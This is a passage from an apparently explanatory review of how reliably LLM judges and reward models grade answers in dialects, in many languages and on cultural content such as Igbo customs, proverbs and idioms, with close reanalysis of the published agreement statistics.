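On the rule-made text, every model scored mainstream English higher on average, with an effect size (d) between 0.44 and 1.03. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the score differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream version gets the higher score in about 67% of pairs when d is 0.44 and 85% when it is 1.03.

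The researchers repeated the comparison on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English and their rewrites in mainstream English. For these pairs, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred the dialect, and two showed no clear preference.

This second result considerably weakens the case that reward models are generally biased against the dialect. The tweets aren't a clean test, because they came without prompts, while reward models learn from replies to prompts. In the RewardBench pairs, the dialect version is a rewrite of the mainstream original, while in the tweets, the mainstream version is a rewrite of the dialect original. A reward model that merely scored stilted rewriting lower would favour mainstream English in the first set and the dialect in the second, which is roughly what about half of the models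 did. So the study shows that these reward models grade less accurately once rules have rewritten the text, but not that they penalise African American English as its speakers write it. Mire and colleagues themselves ask for human-written pairs in the usual prompt-and-answer form.

The 4-point fall, measured on dialect generated by rules, could also understate the effect of real dialect on a reward model. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, earlier work found that rule-generated dialect lowered models' scores on reasoning tests considerably less than human rewrites of the same questions did.

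When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 reward models still scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in dialect (d from 0.34 to 0.85). This comparison also relies on the text generated by rules. The models may not have been wrong to prefer the mainstream replies, because some speakers of African American English give chatbots lower ratings when they use more dialect features.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) avoided the problem of clumsy answers by changing only the dialect of the question and keeping the answer identical. Eight of ten reward models gave the answer a significantly different score. Averaged over the models, the scores favoured mainstream English on programming problems and African American English on logic and planning, with no clear difference in mathematics. All the effects were small (|d| ≤ 0.25). In one family of reward models, instruction tuning (further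 training to follow requests) reversed which dialect scored higher.

### Correct answers in 25 languages

The experiments across languages cover more varieties and more prompted judges. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges parallel answers from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use. Fu and Liu treated each judge as a separate grader in each language and measured agreement among its verdicts with Fleiss' kappa. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that the judges are not yet reliable across languages. The individual results are somewhat lower, averaging 0.24 for pass/fail verdicts and 0.17 for marks from 1 to 5.

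But every answer in the experiment was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have passed them all. Kappa can then be low even when most verdicts match, as in the earlier example of 100 dialect answers. Working backwards through the kappa formula, from the published kappa and the share of answers passed, recovers the raw agreement. Three of the pass/fail results show how much this matters:

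| Judge and task | Correct answers passed | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B, mathematics | 56.3% | 0.19 | 60% |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, yet its verdicts on the reading questions changed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's did. The average kappa is therefore a poor guide to how often the language changes a verdict. In mathematics, Aya-Expanse passed just over half of the correct solutions, and its verdicts in two languages matched only 60% of the time. Fu and Liu also report lower consistency with English for languages such as Telugu. The data contained no wrong answers, so the study could not detect a judge that becomes too lenient in another language.

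Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, used pairs with a better and a worse answer, which gives a clearer picture. GPT-4.1-mini turned 419 English items into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every error. Four judges then chose the better answer. Their accuracy, with half credit for ties, was:

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
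| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed when the language changed, but judges are unstable even within English. Swapping the order of the two English answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, nearly as many as the 14.2% that changed with translation into Chinese. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a language effect, because random changes would go in both directions about equally. Judging from Claude Haiku's figures, about nine in every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about five went from wrong to right. Imperfect translation could still explain some of the lost accuracy, but a few bad items are unlikely to have caused the instability. When Yin removed the 19 items that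 an automatic check had flagged, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

The most useful results for languages with far less text than Chinese come from *Fairness or Fluency?* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026). They asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1, to choose between the right option and a wrong one on 11,478 questions from a multiple-choice exam that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance in some conditions. The amount of training text can't fully explain these differences, because the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese.

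The gap between English and the other languages was widest in the humanities and social sciences, particularly psychology, business and economics, and narrowest in mathematics and engineering. The researchers attribute this to the cultural and social content of the questions. They may be right, but the exam was originally in English, and translating an economics question into Yoruba doesn't make it a test of knowledge about Yoruba life. The answer options are also much shorter than most chatbot answers.

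### Marks given alone and choices between two answers

So far, answers in the less familiar language have mostly done worse, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. The study used RewardBench and professional translations of it, 23 languages in all. Four prompted judges and four reward models scored each answer on its own. The prompted judges' average marks differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

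The reward models showed the same pattern more strongly, and English scored lowest. Languages that accounted for less of the web tended to score higher (ρ = −0.81). The bias also appeared in two further judges, on both safety questions and difficult chat questions. On the safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed by 0.63 points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by 1.28.

These judges could still usually rank a better answer above a worse one in the same language. But a judge can order answers correctly and still let too many past a fixed pass mark, and how lenient these judges were depended on the language. On safety questions, for example, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ordered 93% of the English pairs correctly and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. With one pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A developer who checked only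 the ordering would have missed this difference in acceptance rates.

A direct choice between an English answer and one in another language is a third kind of task. Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave their judges pairs of this kind and told them to ignore the language. They measured the preference for English as

(accuracy when the English answer is right) − (accuracy when the other answer is right).

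A judge with no preference scores zero. When the question was in English, most judges scored above zero. When it was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B nearly always favoured English, M-Prometheus-14B nearly always favoured the other language, and some of the other judges' preferences varied from one language to another.

These results are compatible with the generous marks. When a judge marks a Hindi answer alone, it has no English answer to compare it with, and its marks can drift upward without changing the order of the Hindi answers. When the English answer is beside it, the judge can react to the difference between them. Aya-Expanse-32B was a judge in both studies, which makes it harder to attribute the contrast to the choice of models. But the two studies used different questions, and only some of the languages were the same. The study of single marks covered 23 languages, but not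 Swahili or Yoruba, where choosing was hardest. A cleaner test would have one judge mark the same answers alone and then choose between them.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) come close to that test for dialect in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English with mainstream rewrites (the same tweets make up most of the human-written set in Mire and colleagues). They asked three models to rate each version from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation, first alone and then side by side. The dialect version got worse ratings on nearly every trait when shown alone, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B and a small GPT-4 model also showed wider gaps on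 most traits, although other versions of LLaMA did not show the increase consistently.

Comparing answers side by side therefore seems to strengthen a judge's preference between varieties, but marking each answer on its own doesn't guarantee generous marks. The dialect tweets did worse in both conditions, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges gave lower marks to answers in low-resource languages when marking them one at a time. One possible reason for the difference, which nobody has tested directly, is that Hindi is plainly a separate language, while a judge can mistake African American English for mainstream English with errors.

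Judges don't always prefer English either. Yin showed them a correct English answer beside its Chinese translation and allowed a tie. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%. Allowing ties may remove much of the preference that appears when a judge must choose.

### Toxic statements in 60 varieties

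The widest test of dialects concerns toxicity, where a difference in grading can lead a filter to remove one person's message and keep another's. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) converted English statements that people had rated for toxicity into 60 varieties in ten groups, including Arabic, Finnish and Kurdish. They made most of the conversions with machine translation or rules. For Bengali, a speaker from Dhaka also restated the sentences aloud, and software transcribed them. Three small models, Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-NeMo, rated each statement from 1 to 5.

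The judges matched the human ratings only 49% of the time on average, after the researchers had grouped the marks into bands. Their average "dialectal consistency" was 96%, which sounds reassuring until one looks at the definition:

dialectal consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in the dialect|.

This consistency score compares a judge's accuracy in the two varieties, but doesn't check whether each statement gets the same mark in both. A judge could be right about half of the statements in standard Finnish and about the other half in a Finnish dialect, and still score 100%. High scores here mostly mean the judges were about equally inaccurate in both varieties.

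Faisal and colleagues also conclude that the judges were slightly less consistent across dialects than across languages, where consistency averaged 99%. But the two scores can't be compared because they are calculated differently. The cross-language score is one minus the variance of the accuracies, and variance squares differences, which makes small ones smaller. If a judge is 40% accurate in one language and 60% in another, the variance is 0.01 and the consistency is 99%. The same 20-point gap between a standard variety and its dialect gives a consistency of 80%.

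Mistral-NeMo's accuracy in the Finnish dialects differed from its accuracy in standard Finnish by 12.5 points on average, and in Latvian the difference was 14 points. The model was most accurate on the standard variety in six of the ten groups, Aya-23 in five and Phi-3 in two. Overall accuracy was so low, though, that some of these rankings could be due to chance. People also rated only the English originals, so the test can't account for translations that are more or less offensive than their source.

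### Why the marks change

The best-supported part of the explanation is that dialect is harder for language models to process. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting questions in non-standard English raised their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and made the models' answers less accurate. Both effects were largest for Singaporean English. Yang likewise found that nine models all predicted African American English less well than mainstream English.

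Part of that trouble could come from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, but how the text is cut as the model reads is not the main cause. Tokenizers tend to cut unfamiliar spellings into more pieces, yet the gap in accuracy didn't systematically shrink when Yang made the models read character by character. Yang trained no models, so the experiment can't show where in training the problem begins.

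The claim that unfamiliarity changes the marks needs further evidence. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether judges simply choose the answer with the lower perplexity. For M-Prometheus-14B, preference and perplexity were modestly correlated (−0.3 to −0.4). Language still helped predict the choice after they accounted for perplexity, especially in low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that judge models give higher marks when they are uncertain, because a model with a weak representation of good Hindi, for example, applies a less strict standard to Hindi answers. Their data show this link across languages, but the explanation remains a conjecture. Reward models gave higher scores in languages whose answers were harder for the model to predict (ρ = 0.81). Within a single language, however, chat answers that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores.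 If uncertainty alone raised marks, these answers should have scored higher too.

Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the ranked answers used to train the reward models they tested. They suggest this may partly explain the fall in accuracy. Testing this explanation would require training two reward models that differ only in how much dialect their training data contains.

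Stereotypes about speakers could also affect marks, and there is good evidence that language models reproduce them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, from 2024, in which Hofmann and colleagues asked models to describe the speaker of a sentence. The models used more negative adjectives for sentences in African American English than for the same content in standard English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports similar bias against speakers of seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic. All the models tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias also affected the models' decisions about them.

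These stereotypes may not always lower the mark for an answer. On the same tweets, the three models in Kondapally and colleagues rated the dialect versions as less articulate, while some reward models in Mire and colleagues gave the dialect versions lower overall scores and others gave them higher ones. The two studies used different models and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Stereotypes may affect the grade more when a rubric asks about articulation or professionalism than when it asks whether the answer is correct. Some of the gap on such traits may also come from informal spelling, which people also read as less careful.

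Naming the dialect can make the bias worse. In the German study, models showed more bias when the prompt said that someone spoke a dialect than when they had to infer it from the text. Kondapally and colleagues found mixed results. Labels increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model when they compared two tweets, but DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA were somewhat less biased with labels when they rated one tweet at a time. Dialect rubrics usually have to name the variety, because the judge can't check for Egyptian Arabic unless the prompt specifies that the user wanted it. Marking the same answers for correctness with and without the label would show whether naming the dialect lowers dialect speakers' marks.

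## Can a judge tell whether a custom, proverb or idiom is explained correctly?

An explanation of a custom can be well written and consistent but false. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's assessments of explanations of Igbo customs with a native speaker's.

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers drew 296 questions from Igbo community sources, about family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or dropped those the speakers disagreed on.

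Eight models answered 59 of the questions in two to four sentences each, under three conditions: all in English, with an English instruction and an Igbo question, and all in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist, who did not know which model had written which answer, marked each answer from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash then marked the answers of the other seven models on the same qualities, which gave 1,238 answers with both sets of marks:

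| Quality | Weighted kappa | Spearman's ρ | Same mark | Linguist's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural truth | 0.11 | 0.28 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural depth | 0.10 | 0.24 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |

The kappa for cultural truth needs the same caution as the earlier table of 100 dialect answers, because the linguist gave nearly every answer a zero. The average score was 0.054, so at most 5.4% of the answers got any credit.

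The other published figures show the problem more clearly, because they imply that Gemini gave the higher mark for truth in almost every disagreement. The two marks differed by one point on 27.7% of answers and by two points on 12.5%, so the average size of the gap was 0.277 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.527. The difference between the two average marks is nearly the same, 0.574 − 0.054 = 0.520, which is possible only if almost all the gaps were in the same direction. After allowing for rounding, Gemini's mark was lower on at most about six of the 1,238 answers.

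The low kappa comes almost entirely from Gemini's leniency. With average scores this far apart, kappa could not have gone much above 0.12 even if Gemini had ranked the answers perfectly. Gemini rarely withheld credit from an answer the linguist accepted, but it gave credit to at least about 500 answers, while the linguist gave it to at most 67. On about 150 answers, Gemini gave full marks and the linguist gave zero.

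The human grader's strictness could explain some of this. There was only one human grader, and the instructions said to choose the lower mark when in doubt, which would turn some ones into zeros. Strictness is a weaker explanation for the 150 answers, since a zero was for answers that were completely wrong, invented or blank. The linguist did give some answers full marks for truth, including 26% of Gemini's, which Gemini did not grade as a judge, but no more than 4.5% of any other model's. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people grade 100 to 200 answers, which would show how much of the gap is due to this particular linguist.

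The row for cultural depth adds no independent evidence, because the linguist gave every answer the same mark for depth as for truth. The graders agreed well on language quality, but much of that agreement may come from telling broken text from readable text, rather than good Igbo from awkward Igbo. The two smallest models, both 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, broke down when the question was in Igbo, often repeating one word or phrase, while GPT-4o mini got full marks for language from both graders on every answer.

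The same contrast probably explains why the linguist and Gemini ranked answers similarly on fit to the situation but seldom gave the same mark. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average for fit was about half their average for language, which suggests that fluent answers usually got a 1 for fit. Gemini's averages for fit and language were nearly equal, so it usually gave those answers a 2. Both graders put readable answers above broken ones, which alone would produce a high correlation.

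Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from early 2025, and a stronger model might judge answers about Igbo customs more accurately. The paper prints the prompts for the models that answered but not the judge's prompt, so it is also unclear whether Gemini was given the correct answers. If it was, the result is worse, because Gemini could have compared each response with the correct answer.

### Changing Billy to Rohan

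*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) found leniency in a different task, in which seven small models rewrote American school mathematics problems for Indian readers. Two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and five people from different parts of India scored the rewrites from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. The people's averages for the seven models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, and the judges' from 2.71 to 3.56. Each judge's average for every model was between 0.5 and 2.5 points higher than the people's.

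In one original problem, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. In a typical rewrite, Rohan sells CDs to eight customers on Diwali. The name and the day are now Indian, but selling CDs has no particular connection with the festival. On the human graders' scale, a 2 means only proper nouns have changed, and a 3 means the surrounding context has changed too. The human graders' averages are mostly near 2 and the judges' are mostly above 3, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the judges give too much credit for swapped names. The researchers did not test this directly, for example by having the judges grade rewrites in which only the names had changed.

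The human scores aren't a very firm standard here. Agreement between raters was modest, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model, and the scoring instructions may have contributed. Their example of a 2 is a problem in which Gretchen becomes Ramesh, and their example of a perfect 5 is one in which Harry and James become Rohan and Vijay. Only the names change in both. The second apparently earns a 5 because nothing else in it needed adapting, but a rater could easily apply that rule inconsistently. The human raters also scored only 50 rewrites per model, and the paper does not say whether the judges' averages come from the same ones. Even so, the gap between human and judge scores is hard to dismiss for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which got 0.75 from the human raters and 3.21 from Mistral-7B.

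### Selling water to the water-sellers

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning doesn't follow from its words, and a proverb is a traditional saying that usually gives advice. The first example in *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) is the Egyptian proverb "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers." Suppose a judge has to grade four explanations of it. The first is literal, the second and third are invented examples of what a model might write, and the fourth is the meaning recorded in the paper.

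| Explanation | What a judge must know to mark it |
|---|---|
| A village of water-sellers is a bad place to sell water. | The saying is a proverb, and people apply it to things other than water. |
| Do not profit from what your neighbours need to live, because a community should share its water. | The water-sellers were traders, not people short of water. |
| Do not offer people something they already have plenty of. | How Egyptians use the saying. |
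| Do not try to outsmart the experts. | How Egyptians use the saying. |

The second explanation is fluent, draws a sensible moral from the words and doesn't contradict general knowledge, but a judge that knew a little history could tell it was wrong. Egypt's water-sellers lived together and carried water from the Nile to sell in other neighbourhoods, and newcomers would mistakenly try to sell water where the sellers themselves lived. The same history makes the third explanation look right, though, so a judge that knew only the history could easily prefer it to the recorded meaning. The judge also has to know how people use the proverb.

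*Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps a judge to be given an idiom's meaning. GPT-4o marked, from 1 to 3, how well sentences conveyed the idiom's intended meaning, once with that meaning in the prompt and once without it. For sentences that models had written to show how an idiom is used, the correlation between its marks and people's (Spearman's ρ) was 0.78 with the meaning and 0.13 without it. For English translations, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.45, respectively. The drop may have been smaller for translations because the sentence around the idiom gave some clues.

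This is the most direct evidence on the question, since the judge and the task stayed the same and only the information in the prompt changed. The effect is probably smaller for familiar idioms, because Kim and colleagues used Korean and Turkish idioms whose meanings the writing models had repeatedly failed to identify in a multiple-choice test, and GPT-4o may have found many of them hard too.

A reference answer matters much less when a competent reader can work out the meaning from the text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested translations adapted to a particular audience, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. Adding a reference translation changed the judge's agreement with people by less than 0.07, and not consistently in one direction.

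### Judges and people on the same explanations

Few studies compare a judge's marks with people's on idioms or proverbs, and most of them use a few hundred answers. Their results differ widely.

The least favourable evidence concerns Arabic proverbs. For *Jawaher*, Magdy, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 10,037 proverbs in 20 varieties of Arabic and asked seven models to translate and explain ten from each variety. Two people with degrees in linguistics and translation marked the answers from 1 to 5, as did GPT-4o. *Jawaher* reports agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) for the two people alone and for all three graders together.

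The three-way figure makes the judge look better than it was, because one of the three pairs of graders is still the two people. If the spread of marks stays about the same when GPT-4o joins, the three-way alpha is roughly the average over the three pairs, and so

GPT-4o's agreement with a person ≈ (3 × three-way alpha − alpha for the two people) / 2.

| Criterion | Two people | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o and a person (estimate) |
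|---|---|---|---|
| Translation is accurate | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Translation is idiomatic | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| English explanation is correct | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| English explanation is culturally relevant | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Arabic explanation is correct | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Arabic explanation is culturally relevant | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.28 |

The estimates are rough, and a negative one may only mean that GPT-4o's marks were generally higher or lower than the people's. Even so, GPT-4o was a moderately useful judge of whether an English explanation was correct, while in Arabic its marks had almost no relation to the people's. The proverbs were the same in both languages, so a lack of knowledge about them can't fully explain the difference. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models under test, which makes it a poor choice of judge. Magdy and colleagues reported only the people's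 marks in their results.

Attia and colleagues had better results with Egyptian idioms, and their judges had the correct explanation to compare with each answer. GPT-4.1 marked the explanations from most of the 22 models on a scale of 1 to 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked those from the GPT models. On a sample of 220 explanations, the judges' average mark was 2.15 and the human average was 1.94. The judge's mark matched the human one in 62% of cases, was higher in 29% and was lower in 9%. The researchers call the two sets of marks broadly consistent, which is reasonable for comparing averages. A mark for a single explanation is less reliable, because the judge and human marks differed more than a third of the time even though the judge had the correct explanation.

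The most recent judge in this group did best among those marking Arabic. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested English translations of idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco. One of the expressions says that a man has dough in his belly, which means that he is evasive. Three native speakers marked 380 translations from 19 models, and Gemini-3.8-flash marked the same translations with the correct one in its prompt. Its marks correlated at 0.82 with the speakers' average. Agreement among the speakers (alpha) was 0.57 and rose to 0.62 when Gemini's marks were included, so Gemini agreed with the speakers at least as well as they agreed with one another.

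That is a strong result, but the 19 models ranged from very poor to fairly good, so a judge can get a high correlation partly by telling bad models from good ones. The comparison also doesn't include the average marks, so Gemini may still have been lenient.

*VIVID* (2026) avoids the first limit because a single model, GPT-4o, wrote all the explanations of its 200 Vietnamese idioms and proverbs. GPT-4.1 marked them from 0 to 5, and with the best of four prompts its kappa with native speakers was 0.79. It was also almost no more lenient than they were, with an average score of 3.49 compared with their 3.47. Choosing the best prompt on the same answers inflates the measured agreement a little, but probably not enough to account for a kappa this high. So older judges don't always fail at this task. One possible reason is that Vietnamese idioms are better documented online than Igbo customs or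 the proverbs of 20 Arabic varieties, though none of these studies tested that.

### When the literal version wins

Translation allows a check that needs no human marks. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, wrote pairs of translations in which the better one is known in advance. The English "when pigs fly", for example, has a word-for-word French version about pigs and a natural one that says "when hens have teeth". Ten LLM judges scored the translations from 0 to 100 without a reference, and the researchers divided each judge's average for the literal versions by its average for the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means that the judge preferred the literal version. Here are four of the judges, with their reasoning mode on, in four of the nine languages:

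| Judge | French | Chinese | Arabic | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.07 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.30 | 3.24 |

Of the ten models, only Gemma-4-31B preferred the idiomatic version in all nine languages. The other two large models are about the same size, so size alone does not explain its advantage. Marmonier and colleagues suggest training data as the reason, since OLMo's covers far fewer languages. Gemma-4-E2B, a much smaller model, scored literal Greek more than three times as high as natural Greek.

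These were well-known English idioms with ready equivalents in the other language, so the results may be too optimistic for rarer expressions. There were also very few idioms, with only 15 sentence pairs for most languages. The researchers combined these pairs into longer passages, so a few awkward Greek sentences could have a large effect on the results. The judges were all models with downloadable weights, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

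A judge that can interpret an idiom may still accept a literal translation if it treats word-for-word accuracy as the goal. R'baiti and colleagues asked models to choose between the literal and the intended translation of 423 Moroccan expressions. GPT-4.1 chose the intended one 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 39%, where random guessing would give 50%. With six worked examples in the prompt, they reached 96% and 97%. Six examples can't teach a model hundreds of idioms, so these two models must already have been able to recall or infer most of the meanings, and the examples mainly showed them which kind of translation to choose. But with the same examples, Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 45% to 50%.

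### Why fluent wrong answers pass

The Igbo results suggest that the judge often lacked the knowledge to check an answer. On the same 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct option 97% of the time in a multiple-choice version, but only 26% of its free-text explanations were fully correct. A model choosing among four options can often rule out the implausible ones. A judge marking a single explanation has no alternatives to compare it with, and Gemini usually could not have written a fully correct one itself.

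Attia and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge when they asked models to supply the missing last word of a proverb. On average, the models completed 75% of English proverbs and 11% of Arabic ones. A model can still work out what a proverb means without knowing its wording, and the same models chose the right explanation of an Arabic proverb over a wrong one 87% of the time. But a model that has seldom seen a proverb has also seldom seen people use it, and usage is what distinguishes the last two explanations of the water-sellers proverb.

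Without that knowledge, a judge can only check whether the text is fluent, whether it answers the question, and whether its moral sounds reasonable. Invented explanations tend to do well on all three. When the Igbo questions and instructions were both in English, the linguist classed 93% of the answers mainly as hallucinations (invented content), even though most were in good English. For example, Gemini gave GPT-OSS 120B's answers an average of 1.11 out of 2 for cultural truth, while the linguist gave them 0.07. Fluency can't fully explain Gemini's score, because GPT-4o mini's answers were equally fluent and Gemini gave them only 0.67. Perhaps GPT-OSS 120B's answers contained more convincing detail, but Uzor and colleagues do not examine this.

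A judge can find a mistake in a calculation by checking whether the steps fit together, but an invented custom can be consistent and still be false. For example, one Igbo proverb says that a family shares its resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear one. For their multiple-choice test, Uzor and colleagues wrote a false reading in which everybody receives an equal individual share. Nothing in the false reading shows that it is wrong, and a judge with Western assumptions might even find it more natural than the true one. None of these studies compared the judge's own wrong answers with the ones it accepted, so it is not known whether judges share such mistakes with the models they grade.

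The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best reason to think that much of the judges' error comes from missing knowledge rather than an inability to compare meanings. Supplying the meaning isn't always enough, though, since the judges of Egyptian idioms had the correct explanation and were still lenient. A short written meaning also leaves out tone, such as whether a saying is a compliment or an insult. Three Egyptian speakers labelled sayings as positive, negative or neutral, and all agreed on 69% of the Egyptian idioms. On those idioms, the best of the 22 models matched the speakers' label 86% of the time when it saw only the idiom and 89% when it saw only the explanation.

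## Does a judge notice errors that local readers see?

An answer can get every fact about a place right and still read as if an outsider wrote it. *JuICE* (2026), which tests how well LLM judges find cultural errors, gives two examples. In a story set in Bangladesh, a character sits in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a *tong er dokan*, a roadside tea stall. In a story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine stands for peace, but Indonesians associate jasmine with funerals and ceremonies, and in Javanese culture a sudden smell of it can mean that a spirit is near.

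### Thin and thick errors

The usual names for this difference are thin and thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) retells Ryle's example of two boys who each contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, and for a third boy making fun of the wink or practising his mockery in front of a mirror. A thin description reports the movement, while a thick description also explains what it means to people who share the code.

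Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) brought Ryle's distinction to AI evaluation in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to assess AI-generated images of their own cultures and then discuss them in workshops. Some complaints were thin. For example, the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has one particular shape, and the images got it wrong. Others were about missing things (no beaches in pictures of an island), details from the wrong region, such as the style of a sari, or elements that did not belong together. One participant objected to women wearing jewellery at a press club, where women go to protest. Another saw a Western stereotype in the beards on all the Pakistani men, although many Pakistani men do have beards.

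Participants often could not explain what was wrong beyond saying that there was "a vibe". This makes it hard to get a judge to find such errors, because a rubric can only include what someone can describe.

*JuICE* applies these categories to text. Thin errors are false facts about a culture and plain mistakes in language. Thick errors include a wrong connotation, an unnatural combination, a custom applied too widely or too narrowly, missing context, and an awkward tone.

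### Marking the errors

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B write stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The models wrote in English for all four countries, and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali for the last three, respectively. Each of the seven combinations of country and language had 150 answers, for a total of 1,050.

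The annotators were 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them independently read each answer, marked any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. In a second stage, each person checked the other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. After the researchers merged duplicates, 7,470 errors remained, or about seven per answer, and 40.5% of them were thick.

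Other models then acted as judges and searched the same answers. Two readers rarely mark exactly the same words, so the scoring measures overlap:

overlap = (words in both marks) / (words in at least one of the marks).

A judge gets credit for finding an error if the overlap exceeds 0.2. Suppose the listed error is the nine-word phrase "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks only the last four words has an overlap of 4/9, or 0.44, and gets credit. A judge that marks only "jasmine" has an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and gets no credit. A judge that marks a 50-word passage containing the phrase also gets no credit, because the overlap is 9/50, or 0.18.

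The score doesn't depend on why the judge marked an error. The researchers chose 0.2 because its results came closest to another model's classification of whether two marks described the same problem, but the match was imperfect (F1 averaged 0.79). The judge therefore probably marked the right words for the wrong reason in some of the credited finds.

These were the five best judges:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
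|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Recall depended heavily on the type of error. The ranges below cover the six judges with the highest F1:

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language error (thin) | The Indonesian word for soybeans used for soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
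| False fact about a culture (thin) | A degree that the named university does not offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 0.25–0.55 |
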